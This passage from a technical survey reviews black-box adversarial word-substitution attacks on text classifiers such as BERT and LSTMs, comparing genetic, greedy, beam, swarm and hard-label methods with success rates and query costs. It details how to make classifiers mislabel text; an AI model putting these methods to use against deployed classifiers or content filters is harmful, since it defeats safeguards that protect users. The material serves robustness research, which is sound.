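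Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% with an average of 454 queries. Li and colleagues also ran TextAttack's version of the 2018 genetic attack on 50 reviews, which left accuracy at 45.7% after an average of 6,493 queries. The genetic attack took 2,582 seconds per review, compared with 16 for BERT-Attack. Both changed fewer than 5% of the words. BERT-Attack performed far better overall, but the two methods differ in the replacement words they consider, their constraints and the order in which they try positions, so the result does not isolate the effect of using a population.

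### Choosing which word to replace

The order of positions makes a measurable difference. Perturb favours words with many neighbours, which is a fact about the vocabulary and has nothing to do with the victim model. Greedy attacks generally rank words by their effect on the victim's output. Ren, Deng and colleagues, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, combine two measurements for each word i. The saliency Sᵢ is the drop in the probability of the true label when the attack removes the word. The gain ΔPᵢ is the largest drop that any one synonym can produce. The attack then works through the words in descending order of

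softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ.

Li and colleagues tested how much ranking words by influence helps the attack on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. The classifier's accuracy fell to 7.9% when BERT-Attack started with the most influential words, 20.2% when it used a random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least influential words. With the random order, it also changed 12.2% of the words, compared with 8.8% when it started with the most influential.

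*Heuristic-word-selection Genetic Algorithm for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a genetic attack, which Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) describe in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. Before the search begins, the attack removes each word in turn, records the effect on the victim model, and selects the influential words. Each selected word gets up to ten candidate replacements, which must be neighbours within a distance of 0.5 and pass a part-of-speech check. The first generation has synonyms in the most influential positions, and the fitness includes similarity to the original text.

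Fixing the positions makes the search much smaller. If five influential words must all change and each has ten synonyms, there are 100,000 possible texts. But the method always replaces every influential word, even when replacing two would be enough. It also scores influence by removing one word at a time, so it can miss words that matter only in combination.

### GAversary

Singh and colleagues let the search choose the positions again. Their attack, GAversary, uses score-based access to the victim model and represents each candidate as a list of changes to the original text. For the sentence "green grapes are very tasty", the list

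(2, apples), (4, highly)

stands for "green apples are highly tasty". An empty list stands for the original. If mutation picks a position that is already on the list, the new word overwrites the old one.

GAversary creates each candidate in the first generation by mutating the original text five times. Each mutation masks a random word, excluding common function words such as "the" and "and", and estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on each side. GAversary then finds the words with the nearest counter-fitted vectors and keeps the one that moves the victim model's output furthest towards a wrong label, given the candidate's other changes.

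Fitness depends only on the gap between the victim's score for the true label and its score for the wrong one. Selection uses softmax with a temperature of 0.3. Crossover is uniform, as in the 2018 attack. If a second parent had the list (4, really), (5, delicious), the child would always have a new fourth word, and its fifth would be "apples" half the time and "delicious" the other half. The children then replace the whole population. GAversary doesn't constrain part of speech or require a minimum similarity.

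Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradients and takes replacements from counter-fitted word vectors. The film reviews average 20 words and the AG-News articles 43. A sentence encoder scores the similarity between texts, and identical texts score 1.

| Victim model, data and original accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
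|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, film reviews, 76.8% | GAversary | 5.8% | 21.4% | 0.83 | 92 |
| | BAE | 27.6% | 12.9% | 0.85 | 59 |
| | A2T | 44.3% | 13.7% | 0.86 | 16 |
| BERT, film reviews, 84.2% | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |
| | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| BERT, AG-News, 95.1% | GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 0.88 | 218 |
| | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 0.93 | 123 |
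| | A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 0.91 | 27 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most in every comparison, including those with an LSTM. Its results in the table correspond to attack success rates of about 92%, 77% and 23%. News was hard for all three attacks, probably because an article contains many words that point to its topic and the attack has to change several of them. More queries did not always mean more time. On the reviews with WordCNN, GAversary finished in 66 seconds and BAE in 666, presumably because BAE has to run BERT to find replacement words. When the attacks targeted BERT, GAversary took 1,547 seconds and BAE took 1,484.

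Part of GAversary's advantage comes from looser rules. It changed well over one and a half times as many words as BAE and did not use BAE's filters. Its starting point also raises the number of changed words, because each candidate receives five mutations before the search begins. Twenty-one per cent of a 20-word review is about four words, and 12% of a 43-word article is about five, both close to that starting number. A version that began with one change might find smaller attacks. Singh and colleagues did not run the 2018 genetic attack or BERT-Attack, so their experiments do not show whether the new mutation step improves on older ones.

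Several details in the paper are inconsistent. The text gives a population of 60 and says that improvement stopped after 20 generations, while the settings table lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations. The query counts are surprisingly low for either population. Even at one query per mutation, 20 candidates with five mutations each would need 100 queries before any fitness evaluation, but the reported average for WordCNN on reviews is 92. Reusing stored answers might explain some of this. In one published example "the" becomes "per", although the method is supposed to leave such words unchanged. Replacements such as "mister" for "mr" and "crying" for "tears" also look more like neighbours of the original word than guesses from its context.

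All three attacks handle names and facts poorly. GAversary replaced "Congress" with "Senate" in the headline "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours", which Singh and colleagues call a subtle substitution. The article's topic is unchanged, so its label is still correct, but a bill that has passed the Senate has not necessarily passed Congress. A2T changed the day of the vote from Wednesday to Thursday. Singh and colleagues also saw "Melbourne" replaced with other Australian cities, and they propose detecting proper nouns so that an attack can leave them unchanged.

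No human readers judged GAversary's texts, and similarity scores cannot replace human judgment. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE's combination of replacement and insertion scored higher on automatic similarity than replacement alone, but readers found the resulting sentences less natural and recognised their sentiment less often. The victim models that Singh and colleagues tested (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT) were also old by 2026. They suggest newer language models only as a possible source of replacement words.

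## Fitness when only the label is visible, or when there are several goals

A genetic algorithm needs a graded fitness, even when its replacement words are good. The attacks described so far use the probability of the wrong label as their fitness, but a hard-label attacker cannot see that probability.

Suppose sixty candidates each have one new word and the victim model still labels them all correctly, so each has a fitness of 0. Proportional selection would require dividing zero by zero. Softmax gives every candidate the same 1 in 60 chance, so fitness no longer guides the choice of parents. Mutation has no guidance either, because Perturb's four queries all return the same label.

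Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that an attacker learns more from labels when the search starts from a misclassified text. Changing a few words of a correctly classified text rarely changes its label, but changing a few words of a misclassified text often restores the correct one. From each such query, the attacker learns whether a word mattered. Most hard-label attacks therefore start with a misclassified text, however badly it reads, and make it more like the original. The attacker can then use similarity to the original as the fitness and compute it without querying the victim model.

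### Working back from a misclassified text

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) uses this idea in a genetic attack with three stages.

1. **Flip the label.** The attack picks 30% of the positions at random. It replaces the words there one by one, each with a random choice from the word's 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, leaving out any that are a different part of speech. It stops as soon as the label flips.
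2. **Restore original words.** The attack puts back each original word on its own and notes which of the resulting texts the victim model still misclassifies. It ranks these restorations by the similarity of the resulting text to the original, then applies them together in that order, stopping just before the correct label would return.
3. **Evolve for similarity.** A genetic algorithm improves the remaining replacements, and every candidate has to stay misclassified.

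Stage 2 needs both passes because restoring several original words together can bring back the correct label even if restoring any one of them alone does not. Suppose the attack has replaced six words and could restore any one of four without bringing back the correct label. If it restores those four one after another, the correct label might still return at the third. The attack would then keep the first two restorations and go on to stage 3 with four replaced words.

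The fitness in stage 3 is the cosine similarity between the sentence-encoder vectors of the candidate and the original. Mutation picks one of the replaced positions and tries the original word there. If the classifier then returns the correct label, mutation tries every listed synonym and keeps the misclassified text that is most similar to the original. The synonyms always come from the original word's list, as in Jia and colleagues' version of the 2018 attack.

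The first population contains one mutated text for each replaced position. In every later generation, the algorithm picks one pair of parents and produces 29 children by uniform crossover. It filters the children by label and similarity, mutates those that pass, and carries the best text forward unchanged. Maheshwary and colleagues used a population of 30 and at most 100 generations.

Selection in this design only slightly favours more similar texts. It uses softmax without a temperature, so candidates with similarities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have selection probabilities of about 32%, 33% and 35%. Most of the pressure towards similar texts must come from mutation, which always takes the best synonym, and from the filter.

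### Success, changed words and queries

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on five classification datasets. On entailment they attacked BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM. Each test used 1,000 texts. These are the results for BERT:

| Data | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
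| Yelp reviews | 152 | 96.5% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Yahoo questions | 150 | 79.1% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| MR film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| MultiNLI entailment | 10 | 85.1% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| SNLI entailment | 8 | 89.1% | 5.2% | 16.7% |

Against an LSTM on IMDB, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of reviews and changed 2.9% of the words. Maheshwary and colleagues compare this with the 2018 genetic attack, which had access to the scores, succeeded on 97.0% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. The 2018 attack also never tried to undo unnecessary changes, and it worked on shortened reviews, against a different LSTM, with fewer substitutes to choose from, so the comparison does not show that losing the scores helps.

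Yu and colleagues compared the two attacks under equal query budgets. Against BERT on IMDB, with 2,000 queries, the label-only attack succeeded on 77.0% of reviews and the 2018 attack on 50.9%. On SNLI, with 500 queries, the 2018 attack did better, with a success rate of 67.2% compared with 57.2% for the label-only attack. Access to the classifier's scores helped on short sentences, but on long reviews the 2018 attack ran out of queries too early, and its success rate rose quickly with a larger budget.

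Maheshwary and colleagues also removed stages to see what each contributed. For BERT on IMDB, stage 1 changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm then about halved it to 3.1% and raised similarity from 0.80 to 0.89. Without the restoration stage, the genetic algorithm reached 4.2% but ran at least five times slower.

They do not report query counts. One mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for the synonyms, so a generation with 29 children could take up to

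29 + 29 × 51 = 1,508.

In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) measured how many queries the attack actually used on texts of 10 to 100 words, with a cap of 6,000. Against BERT, it averaged 544 queries on MR, 1,740 on IMDB and 3,425 on AG News. Entailment took fewer than 300.

### Successors with smaller populations

In a hard-label attack that uses a population, the attacker has to check the label of every new candidate, and much of that work repeats what other candidates have already shown. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao et al., 2022) therefore keeps a single candidate. It represents the difference between the altered and original texts as a matrix with one word-vector difference per row. It moves the matrix slightly in a random direction, converts the result back into listed synonyms, and checks whether the new misclassified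 text is more similar to the original. It then uses the change in similarity to estimate which way to move next.

TextHacker keeps a population of only four candidates. It uses the labels to adjust weights on positions and words. If the text stays misclassified after a word is replaced, TextHacker lowers the weight of that position and raises the weight of the new word; if the correct label returns, it does the opposite. These weights guide local search and the recombination of candidates. When Yu and colleagues replaced the weighted recombination with ordinary crossover, the success rate on IMDB barely changed, from 81.5% to 81.3%. Replacing the local search with random mutation lowered the success rate further, to 79.1%, and raised the share of changed words from 3.4% to 6.1%.

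*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) again does without a population. After restoring each original word, it recalculates which one to restore next, instead of ranking them all once at the start. For the words that must stay changed, it samples a few synonyms and uses their vectors to estimate a promising search direction.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these attacks, also works on one text at a time. It adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which moves through a large space by random steps and accepts or rejects each one by a probability rule. LBA proposes a synonym at one of the changed positions and estimates how promising the new text is from its fluency, its similarity to the original, and how often changes at that position have flipped the label before. It queries the victim model only if it accepts the proposal. Because it sometimes accepts a worse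 text, it can revisit earlier choices.

The table compares the share of words each successor changes with the share changed by Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which later papers call HLBB, HLGA, HLA or GADe. All the tests use BERT and IMDB.

| Successor | Candidates kept | Query budget | Words changed | Maheshwary's attack in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 1 | 1,000 | 5.2% | 5.6% |
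| TextHacker | 4 | 2,000 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 1 | 1,000 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| LBA | 1 | 1,000 | 3.7% | 18.8% |

By Guo and colleagues' figures, LBA needs far fewer queries than the older attack. It changed only 4.2% of the words with 400 queries, while the older attack changed 18.8% with 1,000. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported only 5.6% for the older attack with 1,000 queries. HQA-Attack also did much worse in Guo and colleagues' test, changing 10.1% of the words instead of 3.6%. Differences in how queries are counted may explain part of the gap, since Guo and colleagues include those used to find the first misclassified text. LBA's lead at very small query budgets looks solid, but its size is uncertain.

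TextHoaxer's advantage was small even in its own paper's measurements. When Ye, Miao and colleagues asked people to rank altered texts by similarity to the original, TextHoaxer and the genetic attack had the same average rank, 3.39.

All these attacks still depend on stage 1, because the later search has no text to improve if random replacement never flips the label. Guo and colleagues started every hard-label attack the same way, so all of them had the same success rate against a given model. Against a GPT-4o model, that rate was 71.7% on MR with 50 queries and 50.7% on Yelp with 200. *LimeAttack* (2023) avoids the random start by building the adversarial example directly from the original text. The successors also replace only single words, whereas *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) rewrites whole sentences.

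### Pareto dominance and NSGA-II

Maheshwary and colleagues handled two goals by turning one into a condition: the text must be misclassified, and among misclassified texts the most similar wins. An attacker who does see scores may prefer to pursue both goals at once. Adding them up requires weights, and the weights can decide the result. Take three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of the wrong label | Similarity to the original |
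|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 1.50 to 1.40. If similarity counts three times as much, A beats B by 3.30 to 3.10.

Pareto dominance compares candidates without weighting the goals. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is better on both goals. A neither dominates nor is dominated by B or C, because it is better than each of them on one goal and worse on the other.

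NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for problems with several goals, uses this relation to select candidates. It pools parents and children and sorts them into fronts. The first front contains every candidate that no other dominates, here A and B. The algorithm then sets these aside and repeats the test on the rest, which puts C in the second front. It fills the next generation front by front, so with two places available, A and B survive.

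If a front has more members than there are places left, NSGA-II prefers candidates with few close neighbours. For each goal it takes the gap between the neighbours on either side of a candidate, divides it by the range of the front, and adds up the results. Candidates at either end of the range get an infinite value. Suppose C had a similarity of 0.90, which would put all three candidates in one front. C's crowding distance would be

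(0.70 − 0.45) / 0.25 + (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.15 = 2,

while A and B, at the ends, would have infinite values. With two places, C would be dropped again, although an attacker might well prefer it as a compromise. The rule keeps the population spread out, and someone still has to choose the final text.

### Three goals and a rewriting network

In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) used NSGA-II to attack sentiment classifiers with score-based access. Each candidate has three fitness values:

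- the absolute change in the classifier's output probability
- the overlap with the original, counting only words in the same position
- the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors from InferSent, used here as a sentence encoder

The overlap is the number of matching positions divided by the size of the union. For a text of n words with k replaced, that is (n − k)/(n + k), so replacing two words in twenty gives 18/22, or 0.82.

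The attack creates its first population by finding the important words with InferSent and combining possible synonyms for them. It keeps 64 candidates and runs for at most 60 generations. Crossover cuts two parents at one random position and swaps everything after it.

Mutation can use a sequence-to-sequence network instead of a synonym list. Mathai and colleagues trained this network only to reproduce its input. Its most probable output is usually the unchanged sentence, but the next four usually differ from it in one or two words. The attack picks one of these five outputs at random. In a combined mode, half the population instead gets typing errors in fewer than 10% of the words. Each error either swaps two letters or replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

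At the end, the attack picks the text with the highest value of

overlap × similarity / L^1.2,

where L is a language model's loss per word, which is lower for more fluent text. The goals are therefore weighed against each other after all, once the search is over.

Mathai and colleagues tested three LSTM classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review excerpts, and on IMDB. One classifier took characters as input, another took words, and the third took both. The table gives success rates averaged over the three classifiers. The baseline, DeepWordBug, is a 2018 attack that misspells influential words.

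| Attack | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym list, no typing errors | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Rewriting network, no typing errors | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Synonym list with typing errors | 63.3% | 35.0% |
| Rewriting network with typing errors | 65.67% | 36.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 43.93% | 18.1% |

The reported improvements of 49.48% and 101% over DeepWordBug are relative. The absolute gains are 21.7 percentage points (65.67% against 43.93%) and 18.4 points (36.45% against 18.1%). Typing errors account for much of this. Once the attack could use them, the rewriting network added only about two points on SST and one and a half on IMDB, and it increased the time per generation from 0.5 to 3 seconds.

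DeepWordBug is also a modest baseline, and Mathai and colleagues did not compare their attack with the 2018 genetic attack. Two features of their fitness function may lower the success rate. One is that the first goal measures absolute change, so raising a review's probability of being positive from 60% to 95% counts as much as lowering it to 25%, although only the second flips the label. The other is that no text can dominate the unaltered one, which has perfect overlap and similarity. If the unaltered text enters the population, it stays there, along with lightly altered texts that are far from fooling the classifier.

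The altered texts stayed close to the originals. On SST, the attack replaced about two words per text, compared with six for DeepWordBug. In a study with 34 users, 94% gave the original and altered texts the same label, and 85% considered their meaning the same. In their abstract, Mathai and colleagues describe the 94% as users who could not distinguish the two texts, which is a much stronger claim than agreement on the label.

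### HydraText

HydraText, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, needs no final choice between goals. Its first goal is to fool the classifier, its second is to change as few words as possible, and similarity only breaks ties. All misclassified texts get the same value on the first goal, so the one with the fewest changes dominates the others. The population can therefore contain at most one misclassified text, which HydraText returns. The search starts from the original text and adds, removes or exchanges one replacement at a time, without crossover.

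With hard-label access, the first goal favors changing more words as long as the text is still classified correctly, on the reasoning that more changes usually bring a text closer to the boundary. The second goal favors fewer changes, so two failed texts with different numbers of changes never dominate each other. This keeps candidates at every level of change but gives the search no real direction. As Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm has to keep trying random replacements until one works.

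Even so, HydraText did better than Maheshwary and colleagues' attack in tests comparing the two. Against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on 96.3% of articles, compared with 91.3%, and changed 8.7% of the words, compared with 11.9%. But it used more queries, 3,804 compared with 3,425, and across all the hard-label tests it needed 19.5% more on average.

Five film fans also judged altered MR reviews that had fooled BERT. By majority vote, 77.8% of HydraText's reviews kept their original sentiment, compared with 63.0% for the older attack. Maheshwary and colleagues had reported 96% for their attack, but on the much longer IMDB reviews. A single poor substitute does more damage in a twenty-word review than in a long one. In one review, which says that a remake "doesn't disgrace" the earlier film, HydraText replaced "disgrace" with "humiliate", and the older attack replaced it with "infamy".

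## Whether a population beats simpler search

Comparisons between genetic attacks and simpler ones have had mixed results. Perturb alone did far worse than the 2018 genetic algorithm, while BERT-Attack and other attacks that work on a single text did better than genetic ones. Neither result isolates the effect of a population, because the attacks also differed in their replacement words or in the number of queries they made. When a population-based attack does better, the gain could come from breeding candidates, a less restricted search space, or more attempts.

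### When greedy search is enough

Suppose every word swap shifts the victim model's score by a fixed amount, whatever else the attacker changes. A sentence starts with a 30% probability for the wrong label, and the best swaps at five positions would add 12, 9, 5, 3 and 1 percentage points. The best text with two changes uses the first two swaps and reaches 51%. Greedy search, which tries every available swap and keeps the best one at each step, finds that text. Probabilities can't keep adding up like this because they stop at 100%, but the argument also works if the effects add up on another scale that rises with probability, such as log-odds.

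If the substitutions affect the classifier's score independently, then for the twenty-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, 160 queries, one for each substitute, would be enough to identify the best of the 20.4 million texts with at most four changes. A population-based search could at best find the same text.

Greedy search fails when swaps depend on each other. Take an invented sentence in which three words have one substitute each, and the attacker may change two of them:

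| Swaps | Probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|
| none | 30% |
| A | 28% |
| B | 29% |
| C | 36% |
| A and C | 34% |
| B and C | 35% |
| A and B | 60% |

Greedy search takes C first, and from there no permitted text scores above 36%. It never tests A and B together.

A genetic algorithm can find the pair because A and B may both survive for a while despite their low scores. If a population contains A, B and C in equal numbers, proportional selection pairs an A with a B with probability

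2 × 0.28 × 0.29 / (0.28 + 0.29 + 0.36)² ≈ 0.19.

Uniform crossover gives both swaps to one in four of their children, so about 4.7% of all children have both. The chance that at least one of 59 children has both swaps is 94%.

In a longer text, mutation is more likely than crossover to complete the pair. Suppose twenty words have one substitute each, and each of the sixty candidates in the first generation has one random change. About three will have A and three will have B. If selection is close to random, crossover puts both swaps into 0.125% of children, which gives a 7% chance of at least one such child in the next generation. About 10% of children inherit one of the two swaps, and mutation then has a one in twenty chance of adding the other, which gives about a 26% chance of at least one child with both. The population helps here mainly by keeping unpromising candidates long enough for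 a second change.

Beam search also keeps several candidates but doesn't combine them. At each step, it tries every swap on each text it holds and keeps the best results, up to a fixed number called the beam width. With a width of two, it would keep C and B in the example, then reach 60% by adding A to B. If the sentence had more misleading swaps like C, a narrow beam could drop B.

A score is submodular if a word swap never adds more to it after other swaps than it would have added before them. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample from a BERT model trained on IMDB. One swap raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own and by 4.8 millionths after another swap had been made. But each swap also helped on its own, so this pair would not have misled a greedy search.

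*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) gives a clearer example of greedy search failing, though outside text classification. It studies attacks on software that infers a program from a few input-output examples, where the attacker corrupts some of those examples. In tasks that needed two edits, greedy search failed where an exhaustive search of the candidate edits succeeded, because the first edit could look harmless until the second was made. Beam search with a width of 32 matched the exhaustive search in every test.

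### Sememes and particle swarms

Zang, Qi and colleagues, in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, divided the attack into two steps that earlier papers had often changed together. The attacker first sets the search space by choosing which substitutes each word may have, then chooses an algorithm to search the combinations for an adversarial example. The researchers proposed a new method for each step and also tested combinations of old and new methods.

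Their substitutes come from HowNet, a lexicon that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. HowNet labels each sense of a word separately, so one word may replace another if a sense of each has the same sememes and both are the same part of speech. The attack replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and adjusts the new word's ending to fit the sentence.

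WordNet had no synonym for "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish". The 2018 method produced five substitutes, including "tart" and "shoemaker", and the sememe method produced more than sixty, including "cake", "cheese" and "ham". Substituting one of these foods is unlikely to change the sentiment of a film review, but "ham" is not a synonym of "pie", and replacing one with the other could change the correct label in an entailment task.

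On IMDB, sememes supplied an average of 13.9 substitutes per word, compared with 3.4 for the 2018 method and 3.6 for WordNet. If a text has ten replaceable words, 3.4 substitutes per word allow about three million possible texts, while 13.9 allow about 550 billion.

The search algorithm is particle swarm optimisation, which Eberhart and Kennedy introduced in 1995 and modelled on flocks of birds. It keeps a population of particles, each with a position and a velocity, and pulls each particle towards the best position it has reached and the best that any particle has reached. In a continuous space, the algorithm moves a particle by adding its velocity to its position. Zang and colleagues had to replace that step because each position in their search is a text.

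1. The attack makes 60 copies of the original, replaces one random word in each, and gives every word in every copy a random velocity between −1 and 1.
2. It queries the victim model for each text, updates the records, and stops if a text gets the target label.
3. It updates the velocity at each word position d by v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]. Here x is the current text, p its own best version and g the best text in the swarm. I is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they differ.
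4. With probability P_i, the text moves towards its own best version, and then with probability P_g towards the swarm's best. In each move, it copies the word at position d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v_d)).
5. The attack may then mutate the text, with a probability that falls from 1 for an unchanged text to 0 once half the words have changed.

The attack runs for at most 20 rounds, during which ω and P_i fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and P_g rises from 0.2 to 0.8. As a result, the texts vary more at first and become more like the best one later. Copying words position by position from a better text is much like uniform crossover, except that the other parent is always one of the two recorded best texts.

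The printed velocity rule seems to have the wrong sign. For a word that differs from both recorded bests, with a velocity of 0 and ω = 0.8, the new velocity is 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, so the word has only a 40% chance of being replaced by the better one. If it already matched both bests, the chance would be 60%, but copying would change nothing. TextAttack's code reverses the sign, which makes differing words more likely to change.

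### What the substitutes and the algorithm each added

Zang and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets, discarding results that changed more than 25% of the words. The greedy method in their tests is the saliency-ordered attack by Ren and colleagues, which goes through the words once. These are the published success rates against BERT:

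| Substitutes | Algorithm | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and language model | Genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| | Greedy | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| | Swarm | 93.6% | 74.4% | 53.1% |
| WordNet synonyms | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| | Swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| Sememes | Genetic | 93.6% | 74.4% | 53.1% |
| | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
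| | Swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The rows for the swarm with word vectors and the genetic algorithm with sememes are identical. Their figures for the LSTM also match, although the two combinations changed different shares of words. This is almost certainly a copying error. The genetic algorithm's sememe row is more likely to be the wrong one, because it would mean that the algorithm did worse with sememes than with WordNet on SST-2 and SNLI, despite having about four times as many substitutes. The comparisons below leave that row out.

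The new attack succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, compared with 87.5% for the 2018 attack. Changing only the search algorithm raised the success rate by 6.1 points, and changing the word substitutes as well added the other 5.1. The substitutes mattered more on the shorter texts. On SNLI, switching the 2018 attack to the swarm algorithm added 8.8 points, and then switching to sememe-based substitutes added another 25.8. Even greedy search with sememe-based substitutes beat the 2018 attack on SNLI by 22 points.

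A looser search space can also make an old algorithm look better. Zang and colleagues let the 2018 attack consider 20 neighbours instead of 8, doubled the permitted distance, and kept 10 words instead of 4 after the language-model filter. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, a bigger gain than switching to the swarm gave. However, the share of its adversarial examples that human readers judged valid fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

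The grid still contains evidence that a population helps. With the same substitutes, the swarm beat greedy search in all 18 comparisons across both victim models, by 3 to 31 points, and the genetic algorithm beat it in 8 of 12 usable comparisons. The genetic algorithm's four losses were all on short texts against the LSTM. But the comparisons don't hold the number of queries fixed, because greedy search stops after one pass, while each population could run for 20 rounds with 60 candidates.

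### The benchmark with a fixed search space

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared the algorithms on attack success and number of queries. They were dissatisfied with earlier papers that introduced a new algorithm together with new constraints and then credited the algorithm with the improvement. They built three search spaces, with substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet and WordNet. In each, they applied strict similarity and part-of-speech filters and did not let any attack change a word twice.

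The comparison covered the genetic algorithm, the swarm, greedy search, beam search with widths of 4 and 8, and greedy search with word importance ranking. The last, like BAE, ranks the words once, for example by deleting each in turn, and replaces them in that order.

Their cost formulas imply very different query counts. Take again a twenty-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, and suppose an attack has to change four words:

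- Importance ranking needs 20 queries to rank the words and 4 × 8 to replace them, or 52.
- Greedy search needs 160 + 152 + 144 + 136 = 592, because it reconsiders every unchanged word at each step.
- Beam search with a width of 8 needs up to 160 + 8 × (152 + 144 + 136) = 3,616.
- A full genetic run needs about 20 × 60 × 8 = 9,600.
- A full swarm run could need about 20 × 60 × 160 = 192,000.

The swarm uses so many queries because its mutation step, at least in TextAttack, tests every available substitute for every word before choosing one. Most attacks stop well before these maximums.

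The table gives success rates against BERT, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack. Yelp reviews are long, and the MR film reviews are about a sentence each.

| Algorithm | Yelp, vectors | Yelp, HowNet | MR, vectors | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking (deletion) | 33.7% / 189 | 91.9% / 364 | 17.0% / 29 | 53.6% / 59 |
| Greedy | 39.5% / 810 | 93.2% / 3,668 | 20.6% / 35 | 78.6% / 214 |
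| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% / 5,546 | 95.6% / 19,810 | 21.8% / 175 | 81.2% / 632 |
| Genetic | 37.6% / 5,098 | 89.3% / 11,015 | 21.8% / 516 | 80.0% / 1,670 |
| Swarm | 47.2% / 20,279 | 96.6% / 62,346 | 21.8% / 2,413 | 82.4% / 2,039 |

The search space made the largest difference. On MR, switching from the vector space to HowNet raised success rates by about 60 points for every algorithm except importance ranking, which gained at least 36. Within either space, the success rates of greedy search, beam search and the two population-based methods were within four points of each other.

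Across the 15 combinations of victim model, dataset and search space, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than the wider beam only once, and it used more queries in 11 of them. On short texts the two success rates were usually less than a point apart, but on Yelp the genetic algorithm trailed by as much as 6.3 points. Yoo and colleagues call it "generally strictly worse" than beam search, which is a little harsh for short texts.

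The genetic algorithm beat greedy search on MR and SNLI in all nine combinations. The clearest case is MR with WordNet substitutes, where greedy search succeeded on 59.4% of reviews, the genetic algorithm on 65.6% and beam search on 65.8%. Beam search needed only 303 queries, compared with 1,063 for the genetic algorithm, and it doesn't use crossover. This suggests that the advantage over greedy search comes from keeping several candidates, as in the two-word example, and that crossover adds little.

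The case for the swarm is stronger. It used an average of 6.3 times as many queries as the wider beam, excluding one extreme combination, and its success rate was 1.2 points higher on average. On Yelp with WordNet substitutes, however, it succeeded on 74.9% of reviews, compared with 67.3% for the beam. Yoo and colleagues did not test beams wider than this one, which might have closed some of that gap with as many queries as the swarm used.

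They also tested limits on the number of queries, up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, importance ranking did best at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook it at larger ones, and the two population-based methods lagged behind. Ranking was less useful on SNLI because the sentences are so short that its initial queries outnumber the queries it saves.

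The population methods also changed more words than beam search on the Yelp reviews that every algorithm successfully attacked with vector substitutes. Beam search changed 3.2% of the words, the genetic algorithm 5.1% and the swarm 6.6%.

### How much search these tests require

In *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), Berger, Riezler and colleagues questioned whether such a benchmark can distinguish good search from bad. They calculated that the vector space's similarity limit leaves the average word with only 0.72 neighbours, even before the other filters apply. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average. With so few choices, an algorithm can often test them all.

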